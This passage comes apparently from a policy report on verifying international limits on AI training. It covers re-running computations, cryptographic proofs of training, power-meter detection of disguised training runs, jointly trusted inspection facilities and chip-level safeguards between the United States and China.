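But an exact match shows only that the declared work happened, and the chips may have done other work at the same time. Cankaya hopes that rounding will reveal unreported requests, since adding requests to a batch often changes the outputs of the others. Yet batch size made no difference when a model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, so a prover could have added secret work to those batches without changing anything the verifier would see. Cankaya suggests requiring software whose rounding does depend on batch size.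 Verifiers can also look for extra work with power sensors, which don't rely on records.

### What remains unshown for training

Cankaya tested only inference. Training also has a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight, and the cluster must then add up these changes across thousands of chips. Some common training software does part of this in an unpredictable order. Alternatives with a fixed order exist, and Cankaya notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has described using them for its V4 models. It may therefore well be possible to re-run training exactly.

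Re-running a segment of frontier training on a verifier's own hardware would be a big step from the tests so far, none of which did this or involved a state trying to deceive the verifier. A rounding difference in inference affects one answer, but in training every step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so small differences build up. A verifier that relies on approximate matching therefore has to use short segments or a generous tolerance. It also needs enough chips to hold the model, or a way of dividing the model into blocks.

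### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a jointly trusted facility. It is a mathematical certificate that a particular computation gave a particular result, and reveals nothing else. To make one, the prover rewrites the computation as equations, commits to all the intermediate values, and answers random challenges that it would almost certainly fail if any equation were false. Sumcheck, a common method, confirms a sum of 2^n terms in n rounds, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds.

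Checking such a proof is usually quick, but producing it is extremely slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026) has the latest measurements. It tested the system from *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) for low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. These are the results for one training step of a model with 7 billion weights on a single A100 chip.

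| Input length (tokens) | Time to prove the step | Compared with running the step |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 38 seconds | 5,000 times as long |
| 512 | 76 seconds | 9,000 times as long |
| 2,048 | 253 seconds | 11,100 times as long |

The slowdown in the system's own published figures was about 1,000 times. Wang co-wrote both papers, so the worse numbers don't come from a competitor. Even at 5,000 times, a cluster that trained a model in 30 days would need about 400 years to prove the training. Full training changes all the weights, and would probably take more computation to prove than this light kind of fine-tuning.

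The prover could commit to every step during training and prove only a random sample, as Xia and colleagues suggest. If proving a step takes 10,000 times as much compute as running it, proving 300 steps of a million-step run would take three times as much compute as the whole run. Re-running the same 300 steps would take 0.03 per cent of the run's compute.

Proving inference takes less computation than proving training. Xia and colleagues measured slowdowns of 249 to 341 times for one layer of a 7-billion-weight model. They also cite a blog post in which a vendor, Attestable, reports proving the output of a 31-billion-weight model at 53 tokens a second on one H100. If proofs of training became similarly efficient, they might be practical for small samples.

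Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove how well a finished large language model performs, because they consider the computation needed to prove its full training prohibitive. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves the model's score on them. Liang and colleagues estimate that this takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, based on timings of its separate components. Such a proof might help show that a model had passed a safety test required by a licence, but it wouldn't help enforce a compute threshold because it contains no information about how much training the model had.

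Even if a proof of training took little compute, it would cover only the runs that the prover declared. The verifier would need snapshots, taps or sensors to find out whether the chips had also done something else.

### The 2026 pilots

Amodo's pilot takes a different approach from Lucid Computing's. It uses DiFR, a statistical method for checking inference that allows for rounding differences. Cankaya says such methods can limit how much a cheat hides in a model's outputs, but can't reduce it to zero.

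Lucid Computing puts its software inside the chips' trusted execution environments, sealed areas that the chips' operator is not supposed to be able to alter. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) reports that the software checks whether a chip is running a particular model or training one, and gives outsiders a yes or no answer. This has the same problem as Shavit's design, because a state with physical access to the chips may be able to break the seal. Planned attacks by specialists at the institute that hosts Lucid's servers should show roughly how hard that is.

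Neither Amodo's account of the two projects nor Free Times gives any results. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* cites a set of chips that Amodo has fitted with sensors, but the paper tests power measurements, not re-running. The most useful results would be the share of false records the pilots catch and the share of honest ones they reject, because the deterrence condition depends on both. Even good results would be mainly about inference, because both pilots, as described, aim to confirm that chips are running an approved model, and neither re-runs a training job.

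## Telling training from permitted work by power use

Chips draw electricity in different patterns when they train a model and when they run one. A verifier could therefore meter the power supply to look for training, without reading the prover's records or software. This would be most useful for checking a rule that allows only inference. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes an agreement that would place roughly this restriction on declared chips.

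### The rhythm of a training run

In a training cluster, each chip does its share of calculating how the model's weights should change. The chips then exchange results, and none can start the next step until the exchange is over. They all draw a lot of power while calculating and less while waiting. Ko and Zhu (2025) modelled this cycle's effect on the grid in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. In their model, a step takes about a second, the chips calculate for 55 to 80 per cent of that time, and their power use drops by about 30 per cent for the rest.

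Real swings in power use may be larger and less frequent. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes equipment to smooth them out, reports that large clusters may shed 80 to 95 per cent of their load in a fraction of a second, and that this happens every few seconds.

Inference servers usually don't raise and lower their power use in step. Each handles many requests at once, and the mix changes constantly as some requests finish and others arrive. Separate servers don't wait for each other, so their power fluctuations partly cancel out. The combined swings of N independent servers grow in proportion to √N, while those of N chips training in step grow in proportion to N, which is a hundredfold difference for 10,000 chips. However, *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the engineering problems, says that coordinated inference can also cause rapid, correlated swings.

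The simplest sensor is a coil that clamps around a supply cable and measures the magnetic field of the current. Inspectors could fit these sensors in existing data centres and seal them against tampering. The state being inspected would have to let the inspectors in, but neither side would have to trust the other's chips.

### Measurements on single chips

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 recordings of five seconds each. They recorded 17 openly available language models, with 4 billion to 21 billion weights, each during inference and three kinds of training. They also recorded the chip idling and doing 24 other jobs, such as sorting numbers. A classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples, correctly identified the work in 97 per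 cent of recordings of models that were missing from its examples. Always guessing the most common category would have been right 55 per cent of the time.

The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in current at the end of each step, which does not occur in inference. The current dips because the chip is updating the weights, which involves more moving of data than arithmetic. The classifier was not detecting the shared rhythm in power use that appears when chips exchange results, since a lone chip has no results to exchange.

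The inference recordings covered only the reading of prompts, which is heavy computation, like training. That similarity made the test harder in one way, but the recordings left out the generation of answers, which any real service has to do.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested a classifier on each disguise after leaving that disguise out of its examples. It detected at least 99 per cent of the training for three of the disguises, and 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised the figure for the fourth to at least 98 per cent. They set this rule's threshold on the same recordings they used to count its false alarms, which makes the rule look somewhat better than it is. The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so a 30-day run would take about 42 to 97 days.

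Chips also measure their own power use. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine readings a second from Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip, and their classifier told training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Over five rounds, they looked for ways to disguise training that fooled the classifier, then retrained it on them.

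The disguises were hardest to detect in the last round, when the attacker knew how the previous classifier worked. When its examples did not include the disguises used, the retrained classifier detected 43 per cent of the training in one group and 87 per cent in the other. Training on several chips at once was easier to detect, with a detection rate of at least 99.6 per cent, although no test used more than eight chips.

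These figures assume that the readings are genuine, so Rahman and Tajdari's method needs tamper-resistant hardware that does not yet exist in a form rivals could trust. An outside meter avoids this problem and can also detect activity elsewhere in the machine. In 49 tests on a desktop computer with a meter at the wall socket, some disguises made the rest of the computer draw 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work, a difference that the chip's own readings did not show.

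False alarms would be a problem at scale. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the half-minute samples that contained no training. If 100,000 chips were running only inference, the classifier would flag about 3,000 of them every half-minute. A verifier would have to wait for repeated flags, or use meters that each cover many chips.

### Looking for anything undeclared

A classifier can find only what resembles its examples, so the verifier has to anticipate how a cheat might disguise training. Alternatively, the verifier can learn what the declared work looks like and flag everything else, which requires no examples of forbidden work. Cheating would also be harder, because hidden training would have to look like the specific work the state declared.

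Tom Kimpson of the University of Melbourne tested this approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using 23.4 hours of current measurements from one H200 running a small model with 168 million weights. The software learned from recordings of the chip idling, reading prompts and generating answers, then scored each five-second sample by how much it differed from them. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that only 5 per cent of samples from separate recordings of declared work exceeded. An alarm began when three of five consecutive overlapping samples exceeded the threshold.

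The inference recordings from the day of the test contained 188 usable episodes of hidden training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The check detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, though 47 began while an alarm was already on. Even a delay a thousand times longer would be negligible compared with a breakout time of months.

The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred. It spent less than half an hour on inference, too short to rule out a rate as high as six false alarms an hour during inference. Even at the rate observed while idle, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 12,000 false alarms an hour.

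The two approaches also differ in what an alarm means.

| | Classifier | Check against declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Labelled examples of training and other work | Recordings of declared work only |
| Meaning of an alarm | The work looks like training | The work is unlike anything declared |
| Undeclared work unrelated to AI | No alarms in Kimpson's test | In alarm 99.8 per cent of the time |
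| Main weakness | Unfamiliar disguises, and unfamiliar honest work | Incomplete or corrupted recordings |

Classifiers can mistake unfamiliar honest work for training. Kimpson tested two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One labelled every sample of honest prompt reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4 per cent of those samples, but it missed one run of hidden training completely.

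Kimpson compares an alarm from the declared-work check to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to ask questions but does not prove a violation. A company that serves many models would need to declare and record each kind of work, and Kimpson did not test how quickly that burden grows.

### How the check can fail silently

If the recordings leave out some of the declared work, inspectors may soon notice that something is wrong. When Kimpson left out idling, the check gave a false alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time that the chip was idle.

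Corrupted recordings are more dangerous. Inspectors have to make them on the prover's own chips while the prover controls the software, so some training could take place during the recordings that set the threshold. Training gets high scores, and the threshold is the score that 5 per cent of the samples exceed. Once training makes up about 5 per cent of the samples, the threshold rises to the level of the training scores. In Kimpson's test, the detection rate for one hidden run then fell to zero. False alarms also became rarer, so from the outside the check would have seemed to be working better.

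Inspectors could test the monitor by running some training themselves, but this might not reveal the fault, because the check still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training at the level of corruption that hid the disguised run. To reveal it, the test runs would have to resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training does.

An honest mistake can have the same effect. When the recordings used to set the threshold included idling but the recordings the software learned from did not, the check missed all 188 episodes and gave no sign of trouble.

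Inspectors would therefore have to control how the recordings are made and repeat them on several days. In one trial, software that used recordings from a single day flagged 29 per cent of legitimate answer generation on other days. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they verify a warhead by comparing it with a reference warhead, because they must first establish that the reference is genuine.

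### A simulated data centre

None of these tests involved a data centre, and results from one chip are weak evidence about the beat of a whole cluster. On a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, the beat changes the power draw by only about 0.4 per cent. Detailed power records from large sites are mostly proprietary, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a data centre with a single meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). They used Ko and Zhu's model of training and their own model of inference, which they have not checked against real measurements. In their simulation, one main job, either training or inference, takes 90 per cent of the computing power, and several small training runs share the rest.

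Real clusters do not keep perfect time, because every step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. The detector therefore has to follow a beat that wanders. It divides five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second stands out in each frame. It then looks for the sequence of frequencies with the highest score

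V = (1/N) [Σ L_j − Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)|].

N is the number of frames, k_j is the position of the chosen frequency on a scale with steps of 1/16 of a cycle per second, and L_j is the logarithm of its strength relative to the frame's median. The second sum penalizes jumps between frequencies. A steady or slowly drifting beat scores highly because the detector can follow it without large jumps. With random fluctuations, the strongest frequency keeps changing, so the score is low.

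When the operator made no attempt to hide, the detector found at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A simpler test, which looked for a fixed frequency, found 98 per cent of runs with a steady beat but only 23 per cent when the beat drifted moderately. The meter can be fairly basic, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent.

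A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per five minutes would mean about three false alarms a day at every honest site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive five-minute periods and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, the combined test raised three false alarms.

They also tried eight kinds of disguise at various strengths. The detector found at least 95 per cent of the training in 43 of the 46 cases. The most effective disguise hid 73 per cent of the five-minute periods of training, but the combined test caught 44 per cent of the runs that used it within an hour and 87 per cent within a day. Watching for longer would have caught almost none of the rest.

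In a small experiment with a language model of 30 million weights, training with the most effective disguise took 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result, or 81 per cent more after some tuning. Another disguise took 267 per cent more, and the test caught every such run within six hours. Nobody knows whether disguise would add a similar proportion of compute at the frontier, and a state with plenty of declared chips might accept a run that took twice as much.

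An 87 per cent chance of detection is just enough to deter a state that would gain 10 if undetected and lose 2 if caught, for which the threshold is 83 per cent. It is not enough to deter a state that would gain 1,000 or lose 30, for which the threshold is 97 per cent.

### From the simulation to real sites

A real site could differ from the simulation. If its steps take several seconds, as *EasyRider* suggests they can, the beat may be too slow for the frequency range that Kimpson and colleagues searched. The verifier could search lower frequencies, but would need longer frames.

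Other regular loads can look like training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five of them, including user requests that arrive in regular bursts and a power controller that switches on and off. Their detection methods misclassified each as training at least 97 per cent of the time. A verifier could keep a list of known sources of regular power swings at each site, as astronomers do for gravitational-wave detectors.

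Honest operators may also remove the signal to protect the grid. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) discusses energy storage that smooths out swings in power use, and possible limits on how much a data centre's demand may oscillate. At a site with such storage, the verifier would need meters between the storage and the chips. If the storage is inside the racks, the verifier would need many more meters and much closer access.

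*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) measured a larger system, recording the power use of eight machines while they trained a model with 70 billion weights. Power use fluctuated, and individual machines showed dips that probably occurred while chips waited for results from others. This supports the basic idea but does not test whether a meter outside a building could detect the rhythm of training. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes the lack of real-world data on how data centres' power demand fluctuates.

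A training run that spans several data centres might show up in the grid itself. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, propose looking for it in readings that grid operators already take every second. They calculate how much of the variation at N substations a single shared pattern can explain. If every pair of substations has the same correlation ρ, that share is

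(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

For three substations, this measure is 0.33 when their loads are unrelated and 0.87 when the correlation between them (ρ) is 0.8. Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid with three AI data centres. The method relies on swings that last 10 to 30 seconds, because readings taken once a second would miss a one-second beat. They designed it to protect the grid, so they did not consider a data-centre operator trying to hide. A verifier would also need honest data from the rival's grid operators.

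### Why power cannot measure the amount of work

A compute threshold requires the verifier to know how much work the chips did as well as what kind. Every operation takes energy, so total energy use might seem to reveal the total number of operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show why it reveals much less than that. The energy that a meter records is

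E = r₁C₁ + r₂C₂ + E₀,

where C₁ and C₂ are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r₁ and r₂ are the energy per operation, and E₀ is overhead such as cooling. The verifier sees only E, and it has the prover's word for C₁.

The energy per operation varies widely. On an A100, it changed by a factor of 13.5 depending on the format in which the chip stored numbers, and by a factor of almost two depending on the values of those numbers. A high reading could therefore come from hidden work or from declared work that used a lot of energy. The verifier has to accept any total that the declared work could have produced, which makes it possible to hide some undeclared work.

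Kimpson and colleagues calculated the most work that could stay hidden, as a share of what the machine can do in the declared number format. The conditions in each row of the table also apply to the rows below it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most work that could stay hidden |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy the declared work takes, from re-running it | 34% |
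| Hidden work takes at least as much energy per operation as a tested part of a language model | 7.1% |
| The chip was already warmed up | 5.9% |

The first figure exceeds 100 per cent because hidden work could use a format that the chip processes faster. All four figures are upper limits that a real cheat might not reach. But in an experiment under the conditions of the first row, the team hid work equal to 41 per cent of capacity without raising the energy total above what honest work could have used.

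The lower figures depend on conditions that a verifier may be unable to meet. Re-running helps only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed during the original run, and no method of checking this is ready for use. Without that information, the limit stays at about 100 per cent. The figures also come from a few A100s and their built-in energy counters, and an outside meter on a whole building would be less precise. Even if the best figure, 5.9 per cent, applied to a site with 100,000 H100s, that share of its capacity would perform 10^26 operations in about 196 days.

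Power meters are better suited to enforcing a ban on all training at a site than a cap on the size of each run. If a site may do some training, its permitted runs will also produce regular power fluctuations, and inspectors can't reliably work out the size of a run from the meter readings. An agreement could avoid this problem by reserving some data centres for inference, as long as training and inference remain distinct enough to separate.

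*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the split of compute between training and inference reveals little about whether a state is obeying more detailed rules. It proposes capturing evidence about individual workloads instead. This objection is weaker against a simple ban on training, but it applies to any agreement that also restricts what finished models may do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives the example of a model that can carry out forbidden research. Power monitoring might correctly classify that work as inference and raise no alarm.

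## Proving compliance without giving up secrets

Re-running a training job and metering its power both bring a rival's instruments close to things a state would normally hide. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Training code can contain years of research, records of military work reveal plans, and a data centre's location could help an enemy bomb it. Instruments supplied by the verifier could be used to spy on the prover or shut down its chips in a crisis, while instruments supplied by the prover could falsely report compliance.

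Inspectors can't detect a forbidden computation by examining the building instead of the data, because the computation leaves no physical trace there, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, even a person in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is computing without special tools.

Some of these tools would reveal too much. *Verification for International AI Governance* warns that a spy could extract data from a chip by reading its power use 1,000 times a second, even if the chip uses confidential computing, a hardware feature meant to hide programs and data from the machine's operator. Readings that combine many chips don't pose the same danger. The building-level detector that Kimpson and colleagues simulated needs only about two readings a second, so a power meter could be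 useful without recording the rapid readings a spy could exploit.

### Information barriers and the Joint Verification Experiment

Nuclear specialists have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. The radiation from a warhead can show whether it contains weapons-grade plutonium, but a full reading would also reveal details of the design. An information barrier is a sealed box containing a detector and a simple computer. The computer compares the reading with agreed thresholds, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. American, Russian and IAEA experts developed the idea together from 1996, and Britain and Norway later built a device together.

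The host needs to know that the box, called an information barrier, stores and transmits nothing, and the inspector needs to know that its light isn't wired to stay green. Designers therefore use a few simple parts. They can also build spare copies, so that one side can pick a box at random for the inspection and the other can take a second one apart. Information barriers have been tested in laboratories, but no treaty has yet relied on one to inspect warheads.

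An information barrier for AI would be much harder to build. A plutonium detector runs one fixed test on a few measurements, while a device that checks a training run must process terabytes of data and may need new tests as training methods change. Complicated equipment also has more places to hide a back door, a secret feature that lets someone monitor or control the device.

The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment shows how rivals can test such equipment before they rely on it. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to measure explosions under their 1974 treaty limiting underground nuclear tests. The Americans wanted to bury a sensor cable near the bomb, and the Soviets preferred distant seismometers. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The two governments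 agreed on detailed verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

### A facility that neither side controls alone

A jointly trusted facility would be an information barrier the size of a data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes one in a neutral country. The prover would send it the data behind the hashes that the prover's own data centre had produced.

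Baker and colleagues divide control of such a site between the verifier and the prover. The verifier supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust their results. The prover controls everything around them, including the cables, the doors and perhaps a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, so it can trust that only the agreed information gets out. The prover therefore has to load its secrets onto its rival's computers and rely on these physical controls to contain them.

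A strict limit on output reduces this risk. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a one-terabyte model has about eight trillion bits, so even 10,000 answers could not reveal its weights. They could still reveal something smaller, such as whether the training data included files from a particular weapons programme. The prover could prevent this by reading every question in advance, but then no test could be secret. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that the verifier could keep some tests hidden while the prover runs software that checks them for signs of spying. It is not yet known whether such software would catch a cleverly written test.

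The report also describes a fallback for disputes that software can't settle. Human assessors could look at the secret material, then live apart from most of society for a time so that they could not pass it on. The facility could have no data connection to the outside, and something as simple as a flag visible from a distance could show observers the verdict.

A check is most useful if it finishes before the prover can use the model. Hardware in the prover's data centre could encrypt new weights with two keys, one from each side, so that nobody could read them until the check was complete. This would address Daley's worry about discovering a violation only after the model has been copied. But the verifier could also block a legitimate model by refusing to release its key, so the prover would want rules on when the verifier may refuse.

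States could begin building such a facility immediately, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, but there is no publicly known robust solution to its security problems. Few institutions, if any, can withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states. A facility that regularly received both powers' best models would also attract every other intelligence service. The host country could seize it by force, which is one reason to let each side destroy the memory inside.

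### Devices that both sides can take apart

Monitoring devices would have to sit in the prover's data centres, where both sides would find them harder to guard. Baker and colleagues propose that both states use the same simple, open design, which each has examined. The prover would scan every device before installation, take a random sample apart and limit what the rest can transmit. The verifier would watch the supply chain, seal the devices and later open some to look for tampering.

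A network tap or power sensor can use older, simpler chips. Engineers can photograph the circuits of these chips and compare them with the published design. The two sides could also make the chips together in an older factory without exposing the industry's most valuable trade secrets.

Random sampling protects the verifier better than the prover. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 devices and inspectors take 300 apart. If the prover has altered 100 devices to hide a large training run, the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But if the verifier has hidden a transmitter in a single device, a sample of the same size gives the prover only a 3 per cent chance of finding it. The prover therefore has to rely mainly on controlling what leaves the building.

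Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway so that neither side would have to trust the other's electronics. They cite a 2026 survey that concluded no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. For example, an attacker could swap in a different piece of silicon during packaging, and nobody can repair such a flaw later.

Alternatively, the prover, the verifier and a third party could each supply a device that hashes the same traffic. If the hashes differ, all three find out. Each party then has to trust only its own device, although a faulty or sabotaged device could cause false alarms. Only the prover's device would keep a copy of the data.

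These arrangements become expensive when inspectors want precise results. Baker and colleagues say that small margins of error might require a device for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. One device per server rack would be much cheaper, but more undeclared work could go undetected.

### Chips that report or restrict their own work

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the information barrier around the AI chip. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the chip and a second, simpler "guarantee processor" that handles everything going in or out. The guarantee processors in a cluster could combine their records and sign a statement that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without giving the exact figure. Opening the enclosure would erase the secret keys needed to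 sign such statements and could permanently disable the chip.

The guarantee processor could enforce rules as well as report on them. It might halt a training run that exceeds the agreed limit, or stop the chip if the owner fails to install a required update, which might be due every three months, for example. The chip's owner could set the rules alone, or changes could require approval from several states.

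Everyone would have to trust the guarantee processor. *Part II* of the same series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests publishing the processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. It also suggests using three processors from different manufacturers, with a vote to settle any disagreement between their results. This would make it harder for one manufacturer to falsify a result, but it would also give three manufacturers a chance to sabotage the chip.

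Simpler restrictions would reveal less about the prover's work. A bandwidth limit, for example, would let a fixed group of chips communicate quickly with each other but slow their connections to all other chips, to less than a gigabyte a second in one proposal. The verifier would not need to see any models or data. But Ansari reports that developers have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. If frontier training could work this way, a bandwidth limit would stop very little of it.

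Time-limited licences are a more forceful option. In one design, a chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. Another design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, and each block stops part of the chip from working unless the block receives a valid licence. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up about half a per cent of an H100's transistors, though Ansari thinks that is too few transistors to protect the blocks well against physical attacks.

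The choice of who issues the licences matters at least as much as the circuit design.

| Who issues licences | Benefit | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier | It can stop a violation | It can also shut down a rival's lawful work |
| The prover, with the verifier watching | No rival holds an off-switch | The verifier can only detect a violation |
| Several states together | No state can approve a run alone | If all must agree, any one can block a licence |

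The middle arrangement seems the most realistic between rivals, since governments are unlikely to let an adversary switch off their data centres. It still requires the verifier to know that no chip can run without a licence. Ansari notes that even the IAEA, which governments often treat as a model, has no power to disable nuclear plants remotely.

### Nvidia chips, Huawei chips and the 2025 dispute

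An agreement between the United States and China would have to cover chips that one side or the other has strong reasons to distrust.

| Case | What the inspecting side fears | What the host fears |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese inspectors, Nvidia chips in the United States | The chips hide some of their work | Chinese devices steal secrets |
| American inspectors, Huawei chips in China | The chips hide some of their work | American devices steal secrets |
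| American inspectors, Nvidia chips in China | China has altered the chips | The chips contain an American back door |

Inspecting finished chips would not settle these fears. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, nobody knows how to map them all without destroying the chip. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so taking one apart doesn't show that another is safe. Inspectors could watch the chips being made, but companies such as TSMC and Nvidia would fight to protect their trade secrets, and their governments would probably support them.

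Re-running work in a jointly trusted facility has the same difficulty. If American inspectors used Huawei chips to repeat a Chinese training run, a back door in the chips could make a false record appear correct. If they used Nvidia chips instead, differences in rounding would prevent an exact match. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover convert its code to run on the verifier's hardware and that inspectors accept an approximate match. Inspectors could also imitate the prover's chips in software, but one expert they interviewed estimated that this would take about 10,000 times as much computation, which would make it practical only for very small samples.

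The third case in the table has already caused a dispute. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or remote off-switches. The denial could not settle the dispute, because nobody can prove by inspection that a chip this complex has no hidden features.

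In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on export-controlled chips. In December 2025, Nvidia announced software that data-centre operators could choose to install to monitor their chips, including the chips' location. Nvidia said the software could not control the chips.

Such products could give verification engineers useful experience, but their purpose is to help the United States enforce its own rules. If Washington offered the same technology as part of a treaty, Beijing would have good reason to suspect it. Beijing could more easily accept a device with an open design if the same device were also installed in American data centres. Attaching it to the outside of the chips, where Chinese engineers could examine it, would also be safer than asking them to trust something inside an American processor.

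### Making tampering evident

Existing security hardware has a poor record. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's main hardware security features in 2024. Nvidia doesn't claim that its confidential computing can withstand sophisticated physical attacks. A state with its own laboratories and months of access to the chips would be able to mount far stronger attacks than a student could.

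Ansari therefore argues that a treaty should aim to make tampering evident, as IAEA seals do, rather than impossible. A state can edit the circuits of a single chip with an ion beam, but altering thousands would be extremely slow and expensive. To hide a large training run, it would have to alter many chips, and inspectors would need to find only one of them. The parties could then agree to treat a broken seal as a violation, even if nobody knew what the chip had been doing.

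This standard is sensible for chips that were trustworthy when they left the factory. It doesn't protect against a back door that a manufacturer built into every chip, because the chips would show no signs of tampering. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states. Seals would therefore work best alongside methods that don't depend on trusting the chips, such as outside taps and re-running computations.

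Some of the more ambitious proposals also need more than evidence of tampering. Petrie and Aarne say such evidence is enough to verify what a chip has already done. To guarantee what the chip will do in future, its enclosure must disable it before an attacker gets in, since a state that has decided to quit the agreement won't care about leaving evidence. Companies already sell small security processors with enclosures of this kind, and nobody has publicly broken the current top-rated ones. Engineers would have to adapt the enclosures to AI chips, which give off far more heat.

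### How soon the tools could be ready

| Tool | Estimate | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and interviews | Available now | They expose secrets or depend on people telling the truth |
| Devices outside the chips | As little as several months of focused work, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* | Production and installation at scale |
| Jointly trusted facility | Construction could start now, according to the same report | Security against the most capable states |
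| New features in AI chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years, according to Petrie and Aarne; 5.5 to 8 years on the figures that Ansari cites | Design time, then replacement of older chips |

The two estimates for new chip features are not fully independent, because Aarne also co-wrote the study behind Ansari's figures. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to make the old ones useless for frontier work. If manufacturers began at the end of 2026, the process would finish between 2030 and 2034. But the second part of the estimate depends on the world continuing to add chips quickly. An agreement that limited chip production would keep older chips useful for longer, so the new features would take longer to cover most frontier work.

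Governments could replace the older chips sooner, but Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Modifying existing machines should be much cheaper. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card that connects a server's AI chips to the rest of the cluster, since Amazon already fits its own cards to Nvidia systems.

The estimate of several months for outside devices looks optimistic for anything beyond a first installation. Amodo, which is building one of the most advanced pilots, is still working on a single rack a year after the estimate appeared. A larger government effort could move faster, but it would have to persuade two hostile security services to approve every component.

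Ansari rated 20 hardware-based tools and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. Meters that count a chip's operations, proofs of training and built-in off-switches still need research. The tools that are ready include cloud companies' billing records, export controls and physical inspections, and most work best when a government is supervising its own companies.

Verification would therefore have to rely heavily on human inspectors at first. *How to Catch a GPU* compared eight proposals and found that seven use on-site inspectors to check what chips are doing, while only four use features inside the chips. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for missing technology. More access may work technically, but it also exposes more secrets, which Coe and Vaynman identified as the usual reason arms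 control fails.

### Developing the tools together

Some Chinese and Western researchers have begun working on these questions together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November. Inspections seem to belong to the first group, cryptographic proofs to the second, and monitored chips and networks to the third. According to the paper, the methods differ in maturity, and finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

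Proof-based methods appeal to both sides because they require the least trust in the other's equipment. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University, Dong says that modern cryptography can already provide such proofs. This is correct in principle, but the slowdowns that Xia and colleagues measured rule out such proofs for whole training runs.

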